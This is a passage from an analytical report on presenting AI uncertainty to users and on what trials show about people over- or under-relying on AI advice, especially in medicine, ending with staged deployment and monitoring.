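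Whether people accepted a prediction depended mainly on its confidence level, which was either 65% or 90%. Numeracy had no detectable effect on how much the uncertainty information changed their acceptance. The researchers made up the confidence levels, so the experiment can't show whether either format led to better decisions.

A frequency does have the clear advantage of showing how much data there is. An AI that was right in 18 of 20 cases and one that was right in 180 of 200 are both "90% confident", but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99% for the first and from 85% to 94% for the second.

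Colour codes convey less information than percentages, which can hurt or help. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to answer customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, an AI ranked eight prepared replies. Half the participants saw a decimal score beside each reply and the other half saw a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

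| Scores of the wrong and right reply | Lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

The red light probably steered people away from the right reply to the first email. For the second email, two yellow lights indicated that either reply could be right, but the numbers made the wrong one look better.

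This explanation is plausible but based on only one email in each direction. People also did better with numbers on another email, which the researchers could not explain, and the paper is inconsistent about which of these emails had the wrong advice. None of the differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing nine emails. Every participant saw uncertainty displayed in some form, so the experiment can't show whether either display was better than none.

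With an interval, the designer also has to choose its probability. That choice can set the user's threshold for acting, though the designer may not notice. Suppose a grid operator cuts the power whenever the shaded band of a wind forecast touches 50 mph, the speed at which trees may hit the lines and start a fire. A 50% interval leaves a 25% chance of wind above the band, so the operator acts once the chance of dangerous wind reaches 25%. With a 95% interval, the operator acts at 2.5%.

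Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, cite earlier work in which people acted more cautiously with 95% intervals than with 50% ones. They ran three experiments in which 923 members of the public did a similar task. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct choice, paid 2 cents for each shutdown and lost 10 cents if they left the power on in dangerous wind. These payoffs make a shutdown worthwhile when the chance of dangerous wind is above 35%, so a 50% interval suits people who shut off the power when the interval crosses the line marking dangerous wind.

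The researchers also showed the forecaster's confidence in the forecast, such as "low" or "high". This changed people's decisions, and some versions that used colour, transparency or blur had effects similar to those of words. Participants' pay was based on the probabilities in the chart, so the experiments show that displaying confidence influences decisions, but not that it improves them.

### How conformal prediction works

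The usual way to produce a set of possible answers is *conformal prediction*, which works with any model that scores each answer. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, use the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions. With made-up numbers, the steps are:

1. Take 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the developers did not use to train the model.
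2. Give each case an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. If that probability was 70%, the score is 0.30.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a 90% target, the cutoff is the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, calculate the error score that each diagnosis would have if it were correct, and include every diagnosis that scores 0.85 or less. These are the diagnoses with a probability of at least 15%.

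Suppose the model gives a new patient a 55% chance of eczema, 30% of psoriasis, 10% of ringworm and 5% of melanoma. Her set contains eczema and psoriasis. A patient with a 92% chance of eczema gets a set with only eczema, so a longer set signals more uncertainty.

The cutoff works because, if the new patient and the 99 past patients come from the same mix of patients, the error score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes her true diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. A poor model also reaches the target, but with longer sets. The argument fails if the hospital starts to see different patients.

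Conformal prediction doesn't account for harm. The first patient's set leaves out melanoma, which has a 5% probability. If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the doctor should refer her at any risk above 4.8%. A well-calibrated list of probabilities would have shown that her risk was above this threshold, while the set makes melanoma look ruled out.

### A guarantee that holds only on average

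The 90% is an average over many patients and many possible samples of past cases. It isn't the chance that a particular patient's set contains her diagnosis, although Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that call the method "personalized".

With only 99 past cases, the share of future sets that contain the right answer (the *coverage*) also depends on which cases the developers happened to collect, and would usually be between about 83% and 95%. This variation shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so 9,900 cases would make it ten times smaller.

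Coverage can also differ between groups. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 740 of 800 patients with lighter skin and 160 of 200 patients with darker skin. Overall coverage is 90%, but it is 92.5% for the first group and 80% for the second.

*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) shows how high overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a rarer condition. Its test used 10,302 records, three for each participant, from people with Parkinson's disease, people with the rarer atypical parkinsonism and healthy people. A model that gave a single answer was right for 89.3% of the records but recognized atypical parkinsonism in only 53 of 513. Conformal sets included the correct answer for 93.4% of all records and for 503 of the 513 with atypical parkinsonism. However, the sets contained an average of 1.85 of the three possible answers, so doctors would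 often still have to choose between two.

Long sets can also contain answers that an expert would dismiss. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes.

### Do prediction sets help people?

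The best evidence for prediction sets is a randomized trial with 450 people, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, judged the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. Some worked alone, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets, which averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers. The researchers matched the two kinds of list on how often they contained the right answer.

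People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three answers on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. When the researchers increased the average set size for that task from 2.49 to 2.77 answers, accuracy with conformal sets fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets did not consistently save time.

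The model's top answer was right for 67.2% of the comments, so people who saw sets did worse than the model alone. The same was true in the task with names. Nobody in the trial saw only the top answer, so the trial can't show whether a set is better than an ordinary recommendation.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. The researchers asked 600 people to label photographs while seeing no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. The top answers came with confidence scores, but the sets did not. The researchers had distorted some of the photographs with effects such as blur or frost.

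On easy distorted photographs, people with the top answer were right 89.6% of the time and people with sets 79.5%. On hard ordinary photographs with shorter sets, the figures were 55.6% and 74.2%. Results for hard distorted photographs depended on the length of the sets:

| Average set length | No predictions | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 answers | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
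| 91 answers | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In the second row, people shown a set did no better than people with no help, and people shown the other displays did worse. The top ten contained the right answer for only about 20% of those photographs, and many people apparently trusted the list anyway. So a display that helps on familiar cases can do harm when the cases change.

Some systems make the user choose from the prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports an experiment with 2,751 people and 194,407 answers, in which people did better under this rule than when they could choose an answer outside the set. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar rule in a game about fighting wildfires. The 1,600 participants played either alone or with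 an AI that limited which actions they could take. Those with the AI did about 30% better than those playing alone. They also did over 2% better than the AI playing alone, which makes this one of the few cases of synergy, though a small one.

Requiring experts to choose from the prediction set can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose the set leaves out the right answer in 10 of 100 cases, and the expert alone would have got 4 of those right. Under the rule, the expert will get all 10 wrong, including those 4. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) offers a way to limit how often this happens, but reports a trade-off between this kind of harm and accuracy. The expert also no longer fully controls the decision.

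### Equal coverage can widen the gap between groups

Developers can make coverage more equal between groups by calculating a separate cutoff for each. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects decisions in a study of 600 people. In one of the three tasks, participants guessed the occupations of people in photographs. With a single cutoff, coverage differed by up to 11.4 percentage points between age groups. Separate cutoffs reduced this to 2.6 points, but the largest difference in average set size grew from 0.75 to 3.16 answers.

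Longer sets help people less, so separate cutoffs made the decisions less equal across groups. With a single cutoff, the improvement in the odds of a right answer was 1.26 times as large for the age group that benefited most as for the one that benefited least. With separate cutoffs, the ratio was 1.51. In the other two tasks, it rose from 1.12 to 1.33 and from 1.01 to 1.28. Some results for single groups were not statistically significant, but the ratio rose in all three tasks.

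The researchers recommend equal set lengths instead, which is reasonable when every error is equally bad, as in these tasks. But in diagnosis, shorter sets for a group with harder cases would leave out the right diagnosis more often. The evaluator should compare the expected harm for each group under both methods.

### Why an accurate warning may not help

Users can understand a warning and still make no better decisions, because they are often unsure about the same cases as the system. In the trial with 450 people, those who worked alone also did worse on the cases where the model produced long sets.

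Suppose an AI is confident in 80 of 100 cases and unsure in the other 20. Two users follow it when it is confident and use their own judgment when it is unsure.

| | AI correct | First user correct alone | Second user correct alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 confident cases | 76 | 72 | 72 |
| 20 unsure cases | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Always following the AI gives 87 correct decisions. The first user, who finds the same cases hard, gets 76 + 10 = 86 and would have done better to ignore the warnings. The second gets 76 + 15 = 91.

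*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues that found this problem. Confidence scores made people more likely to accept the AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases.

A warning can still help the first user if they can do something else, such as order another test or schedule extra staff, which one planner in the nurse scheduling study suggested. Without such an option, a new format won't solve the problem if users do no better than the AI on cases where the AI's output is uncertain.

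Users may also not know when their own judgment is better than the AI's. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025), in *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'*, tested whether guidance on what people and the AI are each good at would help. Showing uncertainty without this guidance did not improve people's performance with the AI, or their understanding of it, compared with showing recommendations alone. Adding the guidance significantly improved correct self-reliance, meaning that people more often kept a right answer when the advice was wrong, and improved overall performance to some extent. Exploratory analyses suggested that the difficulty and type of case mattered for performance, but that numeracy and familiarity with the format did not.

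Guidance on a system's strengths and weaknesses has to be specific to the task. On a hospital ward, for example, staff might need to know that the software tracks slow changes in laboratory results well but can't detect that a patient looks grey. An organization can write this guidance only after comparing how its staff and the system perform on different kinds of cases.

### Hedges have to fall on the right cases

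Chatbots can express uncertainty in words. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" reduced users' confidence and led them to accept fewer of the chatbot's answers. Accepting fewer answers is useful only if the ones users reject are mostly wrong.

Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which an AI had followed someone else's instructions for placing puzzle pieces. The participants couldn't see the pieces and had to judge from the AI's message whether it had picked the right one. With the original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones.

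The researchers then added a precise description of the piece, plus a hedge on placements they knew were wrong. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while participants still accepted 74% of the correct ones. A real system can't hedge this precisely, because no one knows in advance which of its answers are wrong. The researchers also placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, but this identified errors only slightly better than chance, and the hedges could do more harm than good. Before adding hedges, a developer should check how well the system's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

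### Testing a display on its users

An evaluator can test a display in five steps:

1. Write down what users should do differently when the system is unsure.
2. Have some of the intended users decide a sample of cases without the system, and compare their accuracy with the system's on its unsure cases.
3. Randomly assign the intended users to see the same advice with or without the display. Keep the cases and training the same.
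4. Include enough cases with wrong advice, and vary their order. If they are more common than in real use, weight the results to match the real rate.
5. Measure comprehension, decisions and harm separately.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Ask what the number refers to, which of two cases is less certain, and what each level means for action | Users misread the display or don't know what to do with it |
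| Decisions | Compare the two groups' decisions and reliance, separately for right and wrong advice | Users ignore the display, or accept more or less advice whether it is right or wrong |
| Harm | Multiply each kind of error by its cost, for everyone and for each group | The display prevents minor errors but causes serious ones, or helps one group at another's expense |

The experiments by Fygenson and colleagues are a good model for measuring decisions. The probabilities and payoffs are known, so each case has a best choice, and the evaluator can score users on their choices instead of on luck. But participants had to pass comprehension checks before they could start. An evaluator who wants to know how staff will read a display should give them only the training they would normally get.

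Harm needs its own measure because, as with the two ward alerts, the option with the higher accuracy can do more harm.

Each of the two groups needs about 900 independent decisions for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% correct, and more if each person makes several decisions. A single ward may not be able to collect that many, but it can still test whether users understand a display. If a third of users misread it, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the first ten tested will do so.

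## What trials show about over-reliance, under-reliance and remedies

The experiments on displays mostly compared ways of presenting advice. An organization also needs to know whether its staff decide better with a system than they would without it, and better than the system would alone.

### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

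| People with AI compared with | Difference (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average the stronger party alone did better still. Synergy appeared where people were the stronger party.

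In two tasks from one team, the AI was right 73% of the time. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI when spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with it when identifying birds. Someone who followed the AI in a random four-fifths of disagreements would also have scored about 69% on the reviews. But choosing at random between a person's answers and the AI's can't beat both, so the participants who identified birds must have had some idea which of the AI's answers to doubt. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. That fits the data, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

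If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the relevant row of the table is the comparison with people alone, which clearly favours AI. The last row matters for an organization that could let the system decide by itself.

The averages are a poor guide to any single system, because about 98% of the variation in the second row reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Explanations, confidence levels and the type of participant made no detectable difference. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average result was positive (0.22) but not statistically significant.

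### Explanations with and without feedback

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-analysed all 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues used. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no *outcome feedback* (telling users the correct answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback.

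| Difference from the better of the two (*g*) | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss. Explanations with feedback tended toward a gain, but the interval includes zero and the estimate is based on only 24 of the 370 results. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

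Showing people the correct answers might help them use a system's explanations. A radiologist might notice that the system's mistakes often come with a heat map that highlights the edge of the image, and learn to distrust advice that comes with one. Without the correct answers, she can't learn this, and the heat map may only make the advice look better supported.

However, none of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen tasks that suit people better. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other study characteristics added, and the direction of the results stayed the same, but ten papers are too few for much adjustment.

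In one experiment, Jones and colleagues randomized whether students learned the correct answers, and students' reliance followed an adviser's record only if they did. Their first two experiments, which ran at different times, tested questions that students were unsure about. With feedback, 95% of students adopted the last answer of a model that had been right four times, and 61% adopted the last answer of a model that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Feedback therefore changes reliance, but most students still followed a model after being told it had made four errors in a row. These experiments did not test whether people and AI together beat the better of the two, so the main claim of the re-analysis still needs a randomized test.

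### Physicians who received planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

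Diagnostic reasoning scores across six cases averaged 84.9% when all the recommendations were error-free and 73.3% when those for three cases were flawed. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 percentage points.

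These physicians were still susceptible to bad advice after twenty hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, or whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, because all of them had both the training and access to the AI.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that the loss may be the ordinary effect of wrong information and not automation bias. A doctor who reads a mistaken laboratory report will also make worse diagnoses, and nobody would blame automation for that. To separate the two explanations, a trial needs a control group that gets the same wrong advice, word for word, from a human colleague. A group without advice would show how well physicians do unaided. Hypothetical scores show how to read the result:

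| Group | If wrong information explains everything | If the machine as a source adds to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong advice from a colleague | 65% | 75% |
| The same wrong advice from an AI | 65% | 65% |

The dispute is partly about definitions. Both columns show automation bias in the broad sense, since physicians do worse with the AI's advice than without it. The critics are asking a narrower question, whether people defer to machines more than to other sources. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues comes close to testing this. Language models persuaded participants 83% of the time, and human advisers 65%. But the models and the people wrote their own arguments, so the models may have persuaded more often because their arguments were better.

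Physicians may follow wrong AI advice because they trust AI more than it deserves, or because they would believe any plausible text. The advice harms the patient equally in both cases, but the remedy may differ. Lowering physicians' opinion of AI would help only in the first case. In the second, they need a way to check the claim itself.

### Laypeople, students and clinicians

Experience protects people to some degree. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

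| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group scored almost 37 points lower when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Nobody rated a mammogram without a suggestion, so part of this gap may come from right suggestions improving the ratings instead of wrong ones worsening them.

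Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied laypeople and doctors separately. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. The form of the advice mattered:

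| What came with the AI's answer | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations still produced the best average results because the AI was usually right. If their effect per case, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would beat a confidence level alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

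But accuracy again obscures the more serious error, missed melanomas. Correct answers rose by about 11 points for harmless moles, which implies a rise of only about one point for melanomas. The AI mostly reduced false alarms and did little to help people find cancers.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named possible diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a firewall. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

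The results support a weaker conclusion because wrong advice could do little to lower the physicians' accuracy. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The laypeople chose between two answers and started near 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians and relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This supports some benefit from expertise, but a fair test would use cases that physicians usually get right on their own. The mammogram experiment used such cases, and wrong advice still substantially affected experienced readers.

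Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. In the preprint, written explanations improved physicians' accuracy by 8.1 points less than the prediction alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Written explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

### Experts who leave good advice unused

The skin experiment also found substantial under-reliance, which its headline result obscures. With AI assistance, the physicians' first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, so copying its answer every time would have more than doubled their score. The physicians' three suggestions included the right condition about 60% of the time, but they often didn't put it first.

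*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It also reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The article is an essay in favour of autonomous AI, and the 75% figure counts studies without showing how large the effect was in each.

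The diagnostic trials don't settle whether physicians who reject a system's advice do so out of aversion. A physician who has never seen the system's record doesn't know that it is more accurate than she is, so she may reject its advice for reasons other than aversion. Physicians may also use the software badly, and the paper on the 2024 trial suggested that they lacked skill in prompting the model.

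A newer trial supports the second explanation. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 US clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its answer with the clinician's and comment on the disagreements. Clinicians with this system scored 82% to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources alone. The trial used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, and the models' own scores were similar. Physicians' attitudes may have changed between the two trials, but the redesign more likely explains why the AI improved clinicians' final answers more than before.

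Evidence from real consultations is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish between notes from consultations with the chatbot and notes from consultations without it. This suggests that doctors did little copying, but the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

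### Judging the case before seeing the advice

A common proposal for reducing over-reliance is to make users commit to an answer before seeing the AI's output. Xu and colleagues randomized the order. One group decided, saw the output, and decided again. The other group saw the output with the case, decided, and then reconsidered with the output hidden.

A preprint from Columbia DBMI reports that seeing the AI's output first made both laypeople and physicians more deferential. It classifies participants as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential laypeople was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but the differences were not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. Final accuracy did not differ by order in either group.

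The measure of deference is weak because each person saw only about two cases with wrong advice. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would get both wrong 78% of the time, and would count as deferential. This flaw affects both orders alike, so it doesn't invalidate the comparison between them. But it undermines the finding that deferential users performed worst without AI, since weak performers will often fit the definition by chance.

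Everett and colleagues also randomized the order and found no clear overall difference. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first (95% confidence interval for the difference −1.7 to 7.6 points). On final diagnoses and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies in which teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other.

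Clinicians take longer when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, those who followed this procedure correctly needed 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI went first, which adds about an hour over 40 cases. This order can also bias the AI toward repeating the clinician's diagnoses. When clinicians entered their diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all of them in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Developers can prevent this by having the system produce its answer before it receives the clinician's.

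Asking users to judge a case before they see the AI's advice is therefore justified in fewer situations than its advocates suggest. It gives the evaluator a record of the user's own view, and it may help users catch errors. But when the AI is much better than its users, deferring to it raises average accuracy, so a procedure that reduces deference can cause as many errors as it prevents. Judging first makes most sense where users are about as good as the system or where the system's errors are especially harmful.

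### Practice cases and outcome feedback

Organizations often introduce a system with a lecture. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so feeling influenced didn't indicate whether the AI had helped or hurt. The study had no group that skipped the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture helped.

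Practice on cases with known answers seems more promising, because users can compare their own errors with the system's. No trial covered here tests such practice on its own with professionals. The closest evidence comes from the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which the first four questions worked like practice with feedback. When students disagreed with the model that was always wrong, the share who adopted its answer fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth.

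Practice cases can lead users to trust a system too much if they include none of its errors. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, and many then accepted wrong ones. A vendor's demonstration or a random sample might also show only correct suggestions. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 randomly chosen cases will contain no errors, and it takes 59 cases to have a 95% chance of at least one. An organization can add extra errors to the practice cases, provided it tells users that the real error rate is lower. Otherwise they may learn to distrust good advice.

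At two minutes each, 60 practice cases would take two hours, much less than 20 hours of general training. Preparing them takes more work, because somebody has to establish the right answers.

Feedback during daily work could keep users' judgments up to date, but it is often late, missing or misleading. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. Each user may also see too few cases to judge a system's accuracy. If 9% of a ward's alerts are right, there is a 39% chance that a nurse's next ten alerts will all be false, and she may conclude that the alert never works. Pooling outcomes across the ward gives a more stable estimate than each nurse's memory.

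### Warnings about particular answers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial designed much like that of Qazi and colleagues, reports the best result for a warning. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families.

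Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from the effect of the case-by-case ratings. The ratings probably did more, since a benchmark figure doesn't show which recommendations to doubt. In the terms of the earlier analysis, the ratings could reduce discrimination loss.

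In effect, the physicians received a second opinion from three other models. The errors were relatively easy for those models to catch, because researchers had inserted them and the models were unlikely to make the same ones. Real errors may be harder to catch, because a case that misleads ChatGPT may also mislead the other models, and a green light on a wrong answer could do more harm than no light. A hospital considering such a check should first measure how often it flags real errors made by the hospital's own system, and how many correct answers it flags by mistake. The check also requires three extra model runs for each recommendation, and users have to spend time on every false warning.

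### When the system is better than the expert

These remedies assume that a person should have the last word. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors questioned this assumption in an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to Medical Economics, they argue that once AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, doctors who step in to correct it are likely to make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

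AI has outperformed unaided doctors by a wide margin on several tests. In a study of complex real cases, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases. Twenty internists, tested on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%. In a trial, diabetes patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

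Experts can lower accuracy by overriding an AI that is more accurate than they are. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an expert in 850. Suppose also that the expert is right in 20 of the 50 cases the AI gets wrong, and wrong in 120 that the AI gets right. If the expert overrides the AI in a random quarter of these 140 disagreements, they correct 5 errors and introduce 30, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92.5%. To raise accuracy, the expert would have to be very good at choosing when to override, because more than half of the overrides must be right and the expert is right in only one disagreement in seven.

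The evidence that this happens in practice is less direct. The essay relies on Vaccaro and colleagues, whose experiments all date from before mid-2023, and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone, which does not mean they did worse. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from clinicians with the AI. Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

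The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support doctors, not replace them. Supporters of this view can point to three things that most tests leave out.

A doctor reading a written case has little to add, because the case contains only what its author thought relevant. On a ward, staff also notice things that nobody records. Xu and colleagues found that people tended to outperform the AI on photographs with atypical symptoms or unexpected features. However, staff could also enter what they see into the system and let it decide, so this is a stronger argument for human input than for letting staff overrule the system.

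Another is values, since two patients with the same risk may reasonably choose different treatments, and a benchmark with one right answer per case will count one of those choices as an error. Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In the example, suppose each of the 5 errors the expert removes is a missed cancer causing 20 units of harm, and each of the 30 new ones is a needless test causing 1. The overrides then prevent 100 units of harm and cause 30, although they reduce accuracy.

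The third is accountability, since patients and courts expect someone to answer for a decision. In interviews in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinical professionals considered the ability to override the system an essential safety feature. But a doctor who signs off on advice she can't assess takes the blame without making the patient any safer.

Rodman and Zwaan (2026) want researchers to test the clinician and the AI as a pair. According to *human ai dyads need new evaluation models*, a summary of their article, they ask whether the pair does better than human reasoning alone. That is the right standard as long as a clinician has to be involved, but a pair could meet it and still do worse than the AI alone. To resolve the dispute, a trial would need to include the AI alone as a third group, use real patients with everything staff know about them, and count harm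 as well as accuracy. If overrides still did more harm than good, an organization could keep them for accountability, but it would know how many errors they add, which in the example is 25 in every 1,000 cases.

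## Deciding whether to deploy, and what to monitor afterwards

A system with good published results may still perform badly in a particular hospital, as Epic's first sepsis model did at Michigan. A hospital can limit the damage by introducing the system in stages and writing down beforehand what would make the hospital stop using it.

### Three stages of introduction

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
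|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The system runs on live data, but staff don't see its output | Calibration, errors by group, alerts per shift | How staff respond |
| Supervised pilot | Staff on one or two wards see the output, and a supervisor reviews their cases | Whether staff understand the output, follow it sensibly and can keep up with it | Whether patients do better |
| Comparison | Some sites or periods have the system and others don't | The effect on decisions and outcomes | Whether the effect would be the same in a different kind of hospital |

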